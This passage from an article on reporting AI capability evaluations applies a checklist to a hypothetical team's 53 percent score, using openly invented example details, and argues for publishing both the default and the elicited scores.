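To improve matters, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist of 13 items. A shorter minimum is enough to make most capability scores interpretable. This table applies it to the team's score of 53 percent, with some details invented to complete the example:

| Item | What the team would write |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The developer's native scaffold, with its version number; high reasoning effort; a prompt with a note that no user is present |
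| How the team selected it | The cheapest configuration within 3 points of the highest development score, under a rule written in advance |
| Models and tasks used to select it | The new model only, on 50 development tasks; the final score comes from 80 fresh tasks of the same kind |
| Effort per model | Three weeks on the new model, none on the older one |
| Budget | 10 million tokens per run and four runs per task; 2 million tokens per run for the unchanged default |
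| Alternatives tried | Eight configurations, with development scores from 42 to 61 percent; the default scored 44 percent on the fresh tasks |

The budget entry should give both the official limit and what the evaluator actually spent. ARC Prize's published testing policy caps each evaluation run at $10,000, but the cheapest of the 12 Astra results cost more than $17,000. The individual costs are still useful because they show that the Provider Adapter harness's higher scores weren't due to higher spending.

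The team should publish both of its scores. It should report the 44 percent beside the older model's 48 percent, since both come from the default setting, and use the 53 percent in the safety assessment, with a margin for capability that three weeks of work may have missed. Before claiming that the new model is better, the team would have to give the older model a similar amount of elicitation.
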